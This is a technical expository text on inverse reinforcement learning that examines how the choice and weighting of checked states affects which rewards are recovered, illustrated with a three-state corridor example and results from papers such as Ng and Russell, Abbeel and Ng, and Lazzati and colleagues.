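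Theoretical work on learning from recorded behaviour also assumes a limit on similar ratios. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) gives a guarantee for any evaluation policy whose visitation the recorded policy covers up to a constant factor. If the evaluation policy is the expert, data close to the expert's behaviour are enough for this guarantee. But the loss bound requires a limit on the ratio for a rival policy that leaves the expert's path, and this coverage condition does not provide one.

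### Sampling where the expert goes

Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest sampling the constraints from the states and actions the expert visits. This might avoid the exponential growth in samples, because an expert may use only a small part of a large space. For example, a robot arm with nine state and action coordinates might in practice stay close to a two-dimensional surface, which takes far fewer samples to cover.

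The visitation distribution here covers pairs of a state and an action. A deterministic expert takes only one action per state, so the sample would never include any other action. In the corridor with start 2, it would contain only "right" in state 2 and "right" in state 3. The reward (0, 1, 0) then passes the check with an allowance of ε = 0 if the proposed values are 2, 1 and 0. Both sampled gaps are zero, so their total along the expert's path is also zero, and all six gaps add up to 1, as the normalisation requires. But the expert collects only 1 under this reward, and it could collect 4/3 by moving back and forth between states 2 and 3. The sample omits the gaps for going left, −1 in state 2 and −0.5 in state 3, which would have revealed the error.

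We can easily repair this by drawing only the state from the expert's visitation and checking every action there, but off-path states still go unchecked. The reward (12, −20, 10), divided by 13 to meet the normalisation, passes with ε = 0 if the proposed values are the expert's own. Its only negative gap is for staying in state 1, and the sample never includes that state. The theorem for continuous spaces does not apply, because it requires the sampling distribution to give every region a positive probability.

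De Farias and Van Roy had good reason to sample the states that an optimal policy visits, but their reasoning applies to planning with a known reward, not to inverse reinforcement learning. The expert is optimal for the true reward, while the loss bound depends on the states visited by a policy that is optimal for the candidate reward. If the candidate is wrong, the two policies may visit very different states.

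Random disturbances can make the expert's visitation usable. Suppose every move in the corridor has a 10% chance of going the opposite way. The expert then spends 2.8% of its discounted time in state 1, compared with 43.7% for a rival that always tries to go left. The largest ratio for this rival is about 16, which is large but finite. Without such disturbances, a user can draw half the states from the expert's visitation and half from a broader distribution. This at most doubles the ratio that the broader distribution would give alone, but the broader distribution's half of the sample still has to cover the whole space.

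Constraint generation can also search for violations only at the states visited by a policy that is optimal for the candidate reward. For (12, −20, 10), this search immediately finds state 1, where the margin is −17. But finding an optimal policy takes a lot of computation, and once we have one, we can compare its return with the expert's directly, as algorithms that compare whole policies do.

### Checking beliefs when the state is hidden

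Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, use the states the expert visits. They study experts who cannot see the true state and have to infer it from noisy observations. Such an expert acts on a belief, which gives a probability for each possible state. Even with two hidden states, the probability of the first can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many constraints.

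Their first method takes the expert's policy as a finite diagram. Each node specifies an action, and the observation that follows determines the next node. Starting from the initial belief, the method follows the expert's policy and collects a finite sample of the beliefs that occur at each node. At each of these beliefs, it requires the expert's choice to be at least as good as any one-step change in the action or in the choice of next nodes. With two nodes, two actions and two observations, there are eight combinations to compare at each belief. The witness theorem, a result from planning, reduces these to four. Among the rewards that meet the requirement, the method chooses one by Ng and Russell's rule, which favours large margins and small rewards.

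Choi and Kim choose reachable beliefs because these are the ones that matter for solving such problems when the reward is known, and most approximate planners of the time relied on them. They state that their condition is necessary but not sufficient, since it leaves out other policies and other beliefs. The corridor shows that the second omission can be serious, because a rival policy may produce beliefs that the expert never holds.

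The sample covers more than the beliefs in it. At a given node, the expert's lead over a given alternative is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. If the lead is non-negative at two beliefs, it is also non-negative at every mixture of them. With two hidden states, for example, a lead that is non-negative at beliefs of 0.2 and 0.9 is non-negative at every belief in between, but it may be negative at 0.95.

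Choi and Kim would prefer to guarantee optimality for every belief, but the expert's diagram includes only nodes that the expert can reach from its starting node. Other nodes might be the best choice at beliefs the expert never holds, and there is no way to recover them from the diagram.

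## What is gained by one average over starting states instead of a check in every state?

Instead of testing actions state by state, a method can compare whole policies. It then needs a single requirement: averaged over the starting distribution ν, the expert's return must be at least as high as that of any other policy. For a candidate reward, the expert's shortfall is

(the best average return of any policy) − (the expert's average return),

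and the requirement is that the shortfall be zero. This demands optimality from ν only, not from every state.

Recordings of the expert are enough to estimate its average return over starting states, however many states or dimensions there are. A mistake counts only by how much it lowers that average.

One requirement now contains an inequality for every rival policy, which is too many to list. The mountain-car grid has 28,800 optimality constraints, but with three actions in each of 14,400 cells it has 3^14,400 policies, a number with 6,871 digits. Only the best rival matters, however, and a planning algorithm can find it without listing the others. The usual procedure is therefore constraint generation with policies in place of states. It proposes a reward, finds the best policy for it, adds that policy to the list of rivals, and repeats with a new reward.

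### Ng and Russell's method for recorded behaviour

Ng and Russell introduced this procedure for an expert known only from recorded trajectories. The learner averages the discounted feature totals over the recordings, and does the same for each rival policy by simulating it. With weights w on the features, the difference between the expert's return and a rival's is then a weighted sum of known numbers. Starting from one arbitrary rival, the method chooses the weights that

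maximise the sum of p(expert's return − rival's return) over all rivals so far, with −1 ≤ w_i ≤ 1,

where p again doubles negative values. It then plans for the resulting reward, adds the best policy to the list and repeats until the user is satisfied with the reward.

The corridor shows how a sum over rivals can temporarily go wrong. Suppose the expert starts in state 1, feature A is 2 in state 2, and feature B is 1 in state 3. The first rival always goes left, so it stays in state 1 and collects nothing. The program sets both weights to 1 and returns the reward (0, 2, 1), under which the expert collects 1.5. The best policy for this reward moves to state 2 and then alternates between states 2 and 3, which yields 5/3.

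With both rivals on the list, the program returns (0, 2, 1) again, because the expert's lead of 1.5 over the first rival outweighs its deficit of 1/6 against the second, even after that deficit is doubled. Planning then produces the second rival again. It is now on the list twice, so the expert's deficit against it counts twice, and the program returns (0, 1, 1) instead, under which the expert is optimal, with a tie in state 3.

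Ng and Russell tested the method on a continuous gridworld. The state is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and each action moves the agent 0.2 in one of four directions, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in a corner square with sides of length 0.2 and zero elsewhere. The candidate rewards were weighted sums of a 15-by-15 array of Gaussian functions, and the starting points were spread evenly over the square. The method evaluated each policy using 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps.

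After about 15 rounds, simulation usually detected no difference in true reward between the best policy for the recovered reward and the truly optimal policy. The two policies still typically chose different actions in 3% to 10% of the square. A statewise comparison counts those disagreements as errors, even though they had no measurable effect on the average return.

The lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step. It has no bound on the number of rounds and no rule for when to stop.

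### Matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied both by changing the goal to finding a policy that performs as well as the expert. They treated the reward as a means to that goal. The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the list of discounted feature totals it collects on average from ν. Let μ_E be the expert's list. The return of π under weights w is w · μ(π). If the distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε, the two returns differ by at most ε for all weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. These include the true weights, so the bound holds even if the true weights are unknown.

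The algorithm works as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert's smallest lead over the policies found so far is as large as possible.
3. Stop if that lead is at most ε.
4. Otherwise find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Because step 2 uses the smallest lead instead of a sum, a large lead over one rival can't make up for a deficit against another. The limit on the length of w makes step 2 a quadratic program. The weights point from the nearest mixture of the rivals' feature expectations towards the expert's, and the smallest lead is the distance between those two points. A mixture means choosing one policy at random at the start and following it throughout.

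In the corridor, with one feature per state and start state 1, the expert's feature expectations are (1, 0.5, 0.5). If the first rival always goes left, its feature expectations are (2, 0, 0), a distance of 1.22 from the expert's. The weights point along (−1, 0.5, 0.5), which gives the reward (0, 1, 1) after shifting and rescaling. Two kinds of policy tie for best under this reward. If the planner returns the expert's policy, the algorithm stops.

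If the planner instead returns the policy that moves back and forth between states 2 and 3, with feature expectations (1, 2/3, 1/3), the distance shrinks to 0.23. The next reward is (0, −0.5, 1), under which only the expert's policy is optimal, and the algorithm stops one round later. Both runs match the expert perfectly, but the planner's arbitrary choice leads to different final rewards. The first run gives state 2 the same reward as state 3, while the second gives it a lower reward than state 1.

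The bound on the number of rounds comes from the geometry. The new policy is the best one in the direction of the expert, so it lies at least as far in that direction as the expert does. Mixing it in must therefore bring the nearest point closer. With k features between 0 and 1, each round multiplies the distance by at most

√k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²)

for as long as the distance exceeds ε. The number of rounds is then at most of the order of

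k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

The expert's feature expectations also have to be estimated. With a chance of failure δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Neither bound contains the number of states, and this is the main gain from averaging.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. The discount factor was 0.99, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. According to the bound, coming within 1% of the highest conceivable return with 95% confidence requires about 10 million demonstrations. In the experiment, the learner performed close to the expert after a handful. A learner that copied the expert's action in states seen before and acted randomly elsewhere needed far more demonstrations.

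They also recorded two minutes of simulated driving in each of five styles, including an aggressive one in which the driver tried to hit other cars. The learned drivers reproduced each style recognisably, though not exactly. For example, the aggressive demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while its imitator spent 32%. The weights also looked sensible. Collisions had a weight of 0.234 for the aggressive style, −0.077 for the careful one and 0.009 for a driver who ignored other cars. Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory gives no guarantee about the weights.

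The performance guarantee holds only if the features can express the true reward, at least approximately. Suppose the only feature in the corridor is "in state 2", and the expert's total for it is 0.5. A learner can match this total by staying in state 1 in a quarter of its runs and moving back and forth between states 1 and 2 in the rest. Each back-and-forth run has a total of 2/3, so the average is 3/4 · 2/3 = 0.5. If the true reward is (0, 0, 1), the expert collects 0.5 and this learner collects 0, because it never reaches state 3.

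### Replacing the rounds with one linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, remove the repeated planning. Their unknowns are the numbers x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. These numbers belong to an actual policy exactly when they are non-negative and satisfy, for every state s,

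Σ_a x(s, a) = ν(s) + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) P_a′(s′, s), summed over all s′ and a′.

The left side counts the visits to s, and the right side counts the ways to get there. The recovered policy chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. The same division turns a mixture into a single policy. For the mixture above, that policy goes right from state 1 with probability 2/3 and always goes left from state 2. The mixture never visits state 3, so the division there is 0/0 and the policy remains undefined.

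The linear program maximises a number B, subject to these equations and the requirement that the new policy's total for every feature exceed the expert's by at least B. Syed and colleagues assume that the true weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For any such weights, the new policy's true reward exceeds the expert's by at least B. Copying the expert gives B = 0, so the best B is never negative.

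Suppose a demonstrator in the corridor stays in state 1 forever, and the features are "in state 2" and "in state 3". The program returns "always right" with B = 0.5, because this policy collects 0.5 of each feature and the demonstrator collects none. This is possible because the program assumes non-negative weights, which rules out rewards that would justify staying in state 1.

The program produces a policy and, by linear programming duality, also solves an inverse problem. The best B equals the expert's smallest shortfall over all permitted rewards, and the multipliers on the feature constraints are the weights of a reward that attains it. The best B is therefore zero if the expert is optimal from ν for some permitted reward, and positive otherwise.

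On a grid with 65,536 cells, the program took about 10 minutes, compared with 24 for the fastest of the iterative methods that Syed and colleagues tested. On a smaller grid with 2,304 features, it took 11 seconds, while two of those methods needed more than 20 minutes. But the program has one unknown for each state-action pair, so its size again depends on the number of states, and a continuous problem first needs an approximation.

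The linear program also did less well when demonstrators were far from optimal. In a driving simulation, a reckless but fast demonstrator earned 8.25 on average over random true rewards. The linear program's policy earned 8.84, and the policy from an earlier iterative method by Syed and Schapire earned 9.83, although both methods have the same guarantee. Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies improve on the demonstrator, the linear program does not choose well among them.

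### Why learning the whole feasible set takes a visit to every state

Matching the expert does not require us to determine which rewards are feasible. If we want to determine this for all rewards at once, averaging over ν does not remove the dependence on the number of states. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves this for linear Markov decision processes, in which d known features determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning is efficient in these problems even with infinitely many states.

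The proof uses a task with a single step, S equally likely starting states and two actions. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so one weight θ determines the reward. If the expert takes the first action in every state, every θ ≥ 0 is feasible. If it takes the second action in just one state, that state requires θ ≤ 0 while the others require θ ≥ 0, so only θ = 0 is feasible.

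A learner that has not looked at every state can't tell which case it is in. The number of queries must therefore grow in proportion to S, even if the learner has a generative model of the expert, meaning it can query the expert's action in any state. With a continuum of states, no finite number of queries is enough.

The obstacle is the expert's policy, not the environment. If the learner already knows the policy, as in Ng and Russell's first methods, then for tasks of H steps it can estimate the feasible set to accuracy ε from a number of exploratory trajectories of the order of

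H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. It doesn't help to assume that neighbouring states have similar features, because the expert may still act differently in them. It does help if the features of the expert's chosen actions vary smoothly. A query then settles the expert's action in a whole neighbourhood, but the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space.

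The example also suggests a solution, which is to average the expert's shortfall over starting states. Under θ = 1, an expert that deviates in one of S states has an average shortfall of only 1/S. With a million states, a single deviation removes every reward except zero from the feasible set if every state is checked, but the average shortfall is only a millionth of a unit.

### Grading a reward by the expert's shortfall

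Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose to grade rewards instead of sorting them into feasible and infeasible. They measure a reward's incompatibility with the expert by the expert's average shortfall when starting states are drawn from ν. A reward in the feasible set scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

In one example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake is infeasible, but its score is only 0.01. In *Reward Compatibility*'s version, a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake is just as infeasible but scores 1. The score ignores how a reward ranks the options the person did not choose. Swapping the values of the cake and the soup does not change the score, because choosing the muffin gives no evidence about which of the two the person prefers.

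The algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes one candidate reward at a time and accepts or rejects it. It first explores the environment without using any reward, until it has enough data to estimate the best possible return for every reward it may be given. It then estimates the expert's return by averaging the candidate reward over the recordings of the expert. If each estimate is accurate to within ε/2, the difference between them is within ε of the true score. The algorithm accepts the candidate if the estimated score is below a threshold.

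With a threshold of ε, the algorithm with high probability accepts every feasible reward, along with some infeasible ones whose true score is at most 2ε. Users who care more about excluding wrong rewards can set the threshold below zero. The table shows how much data suffices, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for tasks with H steps and A actions.

| Problem | Expert recordings | Exploratory trajectories |
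|---|---|---|
| S states, any reward | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| S states, rewards built from d features | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Linear Markov decision process | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

The last row doesn't contain S, so the method also applies to continuous state spaces. In a small finite problem, the graded score saves little data, because exploration needs as much data as learning the feasible set from queries does. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better if it must be able to score every reward.

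Judging only a few rewards takes fewer recordings. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality, 8H²/ε² · ln(4N/δ) recordings are enough to estimate the expert's return under N rewards to within ε/2. (*Reward Compatibility* has a factor of 2 instead of 8, which would be correct if returns varied over a range of H, but here the range is 2H.) For tasks of 20 steps, ε = 2 and 95% confidence, this is about 3,500 recordings for one reward and 9,000 for a thousand.

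These guarantees depend on the environment being linear in known features, an assumption that Lazzati and colleagues concede is too strong for many real applications. They did not test the algorithm experimentally.

*Reward Compatibility*, the extended version from 2025, adds experts known to fall short of optimal by between L and U. The score is then the distance between the expert's shortfall and that interval. In the corridor with start state 2, the expert's shortfall is 2 under the reward (12, −20, 10) and 0 under (6, 0, 10). If we know the shortfall is between 1 and 3, the first reward scores 0 and the second scores 1. The zero reward also scores 1, so knowing that the expert makes mistakes rules out this trivial explanation. The amounts of data in the table stay the same.

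Fixed recordings may not determine the score, just as they may not determine the feasible set. In that case, *Reward Compatibility* uses the best and worst scores that fit the data in place of the outer and inner sets. Its algorithm for this case covers only finite problems.

### What the average hides

The average shortfall can be low even when the expert loses a lot from a rare starting state. Suppose the expert starts in state 3 of the corridor with a probability of 99% and in state 1 with a probability of 1%. Under the reward (1, −1, 1), it is optimal from state 3, but from state 1 it collects 1 when it could collect 2 by staying there. The average shortfall is 0.01, the same as under a reward for which the expert loses 0.01 from every starting state.

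By Markov's inequality, the starts from which the expert loses at least c have a total probability of at most the score divided by c. With a score of 0.01, the expert can lose 0.5 or more in at most 2% of starts. This doesn't limit the loss from any particular start that is rare enough. Only a score of exactly zero guarantees that the expert loses nothing from any start with positive probability, and no finite sample can establish that the score is exactly zero.

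The score also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing (12, −20, 10) by 1,000 lowers the shortfall from 2 to 0.002 without changing any preference, so a threshold means little unless all candidates have the same scale. Lazzati and colleagues consider dividing the expert's return by the best return instead. That removes the effect of scale, but adding a constant to the reward now changes the result. They show that no score computed from these two returns alone can be unaffected by both changes and still measure how far the expert falls short.

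Using the worst possible return as well solves this problem. The shortfall divided by the gap between the best and worst possible returns stays the same when the reward is rescaled or a constant is added to it. For (12, −20, 10), the best return is −8 and the worst is −20, so the expert's shortfall of 2 is a sixth of the gap between them. Finding the worst return requires solving a second planning problem for each candidate reward, and the ratio is undefined for constant rewards.

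A reward with a perfect score can still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose the true reward is (0, 0, 1), the candidate is (0, 0.99, 1) and behaviour starts in state 3. The expert's policy is the only optimal one under the candidate, so the candidate gets a perfect score of zero. But a policy that moves back and forth between states 3 and 2 has a value of 1.993 under the candidate, close to the expert's 2, so a learning algorithm that stops at a nearly optimal policy may well produce it. Under the true reward, that policy has a value of 1.33, while the expert's has a value of 2.

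Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a learned reward is reliable for this purpose only if all its nearly optimal policies visit states in nearly the same proportions as the expert does. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not need this condition, because their algorithm checks the feature expectations of the policy it returns.

Many rewards share a score of zero, so a user who needs a single reward must add a rule for choosing one. A 2025 paper that Kim and colleagues cite proposes using a centroid, the average of a set of rewards. For the corridor rewards (0, x, 1), with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average is (0, 0, 1). This is a reasonable compromise when nothing else is known, but the expert's behaviour supports x = 0 no better than any other x in the interval.

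## How does the weighting of states decide which reward is recovered?

If a method draws its checked states from a distribution, that distribution determines which rewards pass the test. A method can also use a distribution over states to weight the margins in a sum, and the weights then determine which of the passing rewards it returns. When the features are too poor to explain the expert's behaviour, the weights determine which part of that behaviour the reward explains, and can even reverse the reward's sign.

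### Choosing among correct rewards

The corridor is small enough to check every state and vary only the weights. Suppose a program maximises

ρ1m1 + ρ2m2 + ρ3m3,

where the weights sum to 1 and every reward lies between −1 and 1. Inserting the formulas for the margins turns this into

−(ρ1 + ρ2)R1 + (0.5ρ1 − 0.5ρ2 − ρ3)R2 + (0.5ρ1 + 1.5ρ2 + ρ3)R3.

The program sets each reward to 1 if its coefficient is positive and to −1 if it is negative. R1 is therefore −1 and R3 is 1, unless state 3 has all the weight, in which case R1 drops out of the sum. R2 is 1 exactly when ρ1 exceeds ρ2 + 2ρ3, because a higher R2 makes it more attractive to leave state 1 but less attractive to move on from state 2 and to stay in state 3.

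| Weights on states 1, 2, 3 | Coefficient of R2 | Reward returned | m1, m2, m3 | Same reward, shifted and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.33 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1, 3, 2 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | (−1, 1, 1) | 2, 2, 0 | (0, 1, 1) |

Both rewards satisfy every constraint, so penalising violations would change nothing. The expert also behaves the same way in both rows. But one reward makes state 2 as bad as state 1, and the other makes it as good as state 3.

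The sudden jump comes from the bounds on the rewards. If the program limits the sum of the squared rewards instead, the best reward is proportional to the three coefficients. After shifting and rescaling, uniform weights then give (0, 0.2, 1), and the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give (0, 0.74, 1). Moving all the weight gradually from state 1 to state 3 takes the middle number from 1 to −1, through the whole feasible interval. With the original bounds, the program can't return a reward that makes state 2 worse than state 1 as long as states 1 and 2 have some of the weight, because R1 is already at its lowest permitted value.

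### When the features fall short

Now suppose the only feature is "in state 2", so every candidate has the form β(0, 1, 0) with β between −1 and 1. Its margins are 0.5β, −0.5β and −β. Ng and Russell's penalty doubles negative margins, which gives the following weighted sums.

| Weights | Sum for β = 1 | Sum for β = −1 | Program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | (0.5 − 1 − 2)/3 = −0.83 | (−1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.17 | β = −1 |
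| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.1 | −0.8 + 0.05 + 0.1 = −0.65 | β = 1 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.3 | −0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 = −0.3 | β = 0 |

(Values of β in between need no separate check, because the sum is proportional to the size of β on either side of zero.)

In general, the program returns β = 1 if ρ1 is more than twice ρ2 + 2ρ3, and β = −1 if ρ1 is less than half of ρ2 + 2ρ3. Between these limits, it returns the zero reward. Without the extra penalty, the two limits would both equal the threshold from the previous example. If states 2 and 3 have equal weights, the program returns β = −1 when state 1 has less than 43% of the weight and β = 1 when it has more than 75%.

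The reward (0, −1, 0) explains why the expert stays in state 3 but not why it leaves state 1. The reward (0, 1, 0) explains only why it leaves state 1. If "in state 3" is the only feature, all three margins have the same sign, so the program returns the same reward whatever the state weights are.

The penalty can cause a similar problem even when the features are adequate. With features A (2 in state 2) and B (1 in state 3), the penalised sum with uniform weights returns (0, −2, 1), which is wrong in state 1. With weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), it returns (0, 2, 1), which is wrong in state 3. Hard constraints in all three states would exclude both rewards, and the weights would then affect only which correct reward is returned.

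### State-relevance weights in planning

Researchers have studied a similar problem in more detail for planning with a known reward. The planning linear program described earlier minimises a weighted sum of proposed values U(s), where each U(s) must be at least the yield of every action in state s. De Farias and Van Roy (2003) call the weights in this sum state-relevance weights in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*.

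If U can be any function, the weights don't matter as long as they are positive. The optimal value function meets the constraints, and every U that meets them is at least as large in every state. The optimal value function therefore minimises the weighted total for any positive weights.

This changes when U must be a weighted sum of a few chosen functions. Take the corridor with the reward (0, 0, 1), whose optimal values are 0.5, 1 and 2. Let one function equal 1 in states 1 and 3, and the other equal 1 in states 2 and 3. Then U(3) always equals U(1) + U(2), so U cannot match the optimal values. If state 1 has more weight than state 2, the program returns (2/3, 4/3, 2). If state 2 has more weight, it returns (1, 1, 2). An agent that plans with the first answer always goes right. With the second, it is indifferent in state 1 and may stay there forever, collecting no reward.

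De Farias and Van Roy show that the program minimises the weighted average distance between U and the optimal values, so more weight on a state buys a better approximation there. They also prove that the return the agent loses, averaged over the starting distribution, is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) · (average distance between U and the optimal values),

where the average weights each state by how often the resulting policy visits it. This suggests setting the state-relevance weights to those visits. But the resulting policy depends on the weights, so they propose either guessing which states a good policy will visit or solving the program repeatedly and adjusting the weights each time.

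In one of their experiments, the task was to choose how fast a server works through a queue of up to 49,999 jobs. Long queues and fast service both lowered the reward. They approximated the values with a cubic polynomial in the queue length and used weights that were multiplied by a constant factor for each additional job. With a factor of 0.9, the resulting policy had an average reward of −2.92 per step, close to the −2.72 of the optimal policy. With a factor of 0.999, which weights all relevant queue lengths almost equally, the average reward was −4.82. The better policy's service rates were suboptimal at nearly all longer queue lengths, but the queue was rarely that long.

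Uniform weights are common because they are simple. Patrascu, Poupart and colleagues (2002) point out in *Greedy linear value-approximation for factored Markov decision processes* that uniform weights minimise the summed error, although a planner would normally prefer to minimise the largest error in any state. No method was known for doing this directly, so they studied how far U is from satisfying the recursion for optimal values. They found that even checking whether the largest such discrepancy is below a given limit is computationally hard. In inverse reinforcement learning, the max-min program is the corresponding alternative to weights, and it also depends on finding the worst state.

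Unlike an exact planning problem, which has only one optimal value function, an exact inverse problem has many correct rewards, so the weights affect which one is recovered even with perfect features. A planner can also try several weightings and simulate the resulting policies. De Farias and Van Roy tried three for a network of eight queues and kept the one whose policy did best. Someone inferring a reward can't choose weights this way, because measuring a policy's true return requires the unknown reward.

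### Weights that a method does not state

Many methods have no explicit state weights but still treat some states as more important than others.

Kamoutsi and colleagues fix the total gap at 1, which gives every state and action equal weight. If the features can express a correct reward, this normalisation by itself only sets the scale. It affects which reward is chosen through their suggested tie-break, which takes the solution with the smallest norm. For the corridor's three rewards and an expert that visits every state, the tie-break gives (−2/7, −1/7, 3/7), or (0, 0.2, 1) after shifting and rescaling. The weighted sum gave the same reward with uniform weights and limited squares, because finding the smallest reward with a fixed total gap is equivalent to finding the largest total gap for a reward of fixed size.

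#### Likelihoods

Other methods model the expert's choices as random and look for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a prior distribution over rewards and update it with the recordings. In their model, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to

exp(αQ*(s, a)),

where Q* is the return from taking a and then acting optimally for the candidate reward. The number α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. The probabilities of all recorded choices multiply, so a state with 100 recorded choices contributes 100 factors, and a state the expert never visits contributes none.

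How much these counts matter depends on α. Suppose all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally probable before we see the data. We take the most probable reward afterward, then shift and rescale it as before. The middle number of the result is as follows.

| α | Equal counts in all states | Counts in the ratio 8:1:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

For α = 1, the results match those of the weighted sum. For large α, they approach the max-min reward (0, 1/3, 1) regardless of the counts, because the likelihood then depends mostly on the state with the smallest margin. Ramachandran and Amir state that when the expert's whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's algorithm corresponds to finding the most probable reward under a particular prior. The correspondence can only be loose, because an action's probability levels off as its margin grows, while Ng and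 Russell's sum increases linearly with it.

Weighting by visits is also less risky here than in a check of one-step deviations. With start state 2, the reward (12, −20, 10) passed that check although always going left was better by 2. Q* includes the value of this alternative, so for α = 1 the model gives the expert's action in state 2 a probability of only 12%. The recordings are therefore evidence against this reward even though they never show state 1. Computing Q* requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward, or at least updating a previous solution.

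*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) assigns probabilities to whole paths. When actions have deterministic outcomes, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The method fits the feature weights by repeatedly changing each one in proportion to the expert's average total for that feature minus the model's. A feature's influence on the fit therefore depends on how often it occurs on the expert's or the model's paths. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to over 100,000 miles of taxi routes in Pittsburgh, so the features of roads that neither the taxis nor the model used had no effect on the weights.

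The starting state affects the result, as in a corridor where each path has two moves and rewards are not discounted. At first all rewards are zero, and the model assigns equal probability to the four possible sequences of moves.

| Start | Expert's visits to states 1, 2, 3 | Model's average visits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0.75, 0.25 | −1, 0.25, 0.75 |
| State 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.75, 1.5, 0.75 | −0.75, −0.5, 1.25 |

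The first update raises the reward of state 2 if more than two thirds of the recordings start in state 1, and lowers it if fewer do. With a strong penalty on large rewards, the final reward stays close to the direction of this update. In the second row, the method also lowers the reward of state 1, because the model visits that state and the expert never does.

#### Baselines and normalisations

*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) multiplies the exponential of a path's reward by the path's probability under a baseline policy. The reward therefore reflects only how the expert differs from the baseline. Suppose the expert chooses the right-hand of two places in 90% of cases. If the baseline chooses each place half the time, the right-hand place must have a reward 2.2 higher than the left-hand one. If the baseline also chooses the right-hand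 place in 90% of cases, the two rewards are equal. If the baseline chooses it in 99% of cases, the left-hand place must have a reward 2.4 higher. The same demonstrations can therefore support opposite preferences, depending on the baseline.

Their method may use yet another policy to generate the sample paths. The method corrects for how often this policy takes each action, so the policy's influence on the result disappears with enough samples that include all relevant paths.

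If rewards may depend on the action, a method also has to choose between rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this choice with a normalisation policy μ. In every state, the average reward of the actions under μ must equal a number the user sets in advance. This constraint, the expert's exact action probabilities and the known transitions together determine a single reward.

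Suppose an expert in the corridor goes right with probability 0.9 in states 1 and 2 but 0.5 in state 3, and the prescribed average is zero. If μ always goes right, the recovered reward in state 3 is 0.29 higher for going left than for going right. If μ always goes left, it is 0.80 higher for going right. Both rewards produce the same behaviour, so the expert's preferred action can't be inferred from either number alone.

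The normalisation policy μ also determines what the data must cover. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the average error of the recovered reward over the states and actions in the data. The bound requires the data to cover the states μ would visit in the long run and the actions it takes. In the corridor, a μ that always goes left ends up in state 1, so recordings that rarely include state 1 would be poorly suited to that μ.

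Averaging over the feasible rewards avoids state weights, but it requires weights over the rewards instead. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives formulas for such averages. In the corridor, spreading x evenly gave (0, 0, 1), but spreading the three rewards evenly over all feasible values between −1 and 1 gives an average of (−5/12, −1/6, 1/2), or (0, 0.27, 1) after shifting and rescaling.

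### Experiments on coverage

Few experiments change only the distribution of states and measure the effect on the recovered reward. Tran and colleagues come closest. They study many experts who share an environment but have different rewards, and assume that the experts' action preferences, expressed as log-odds, are combinations of a few shared patterns. Commuters, for example, might differ mainly in how much they care about speed and crowding. One commuter's choices at a station would then help predict what another would do there.

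When the data are pooled in this way, not every expert has to visit every state, but those who visit a state must between them cover all the shared patterns. If only commuters with the same balance between speed and crowding use a station, we can't learn from their choices how each concern separately affects behaviour there, however many recordings we have.

The researchers tested this by deleting observations at selected states. The reward error grew in the direction that the deletions targeted, but not in matched controls. This is good evidence that the error depends on which observations are missing as well as how many. The experiment changed the data's coverage but not the method's objective, so it does not show what explicit reweighting would do. Reweighting can't replace the deleted observations, because a state with no observations contributes nothing to the objective whatever its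 weight.

Tran and colleagues also describe a trade-off for methods that use a single expert. An expert who acts more randomly visits more states, but each of their choices reveals less about the reward.

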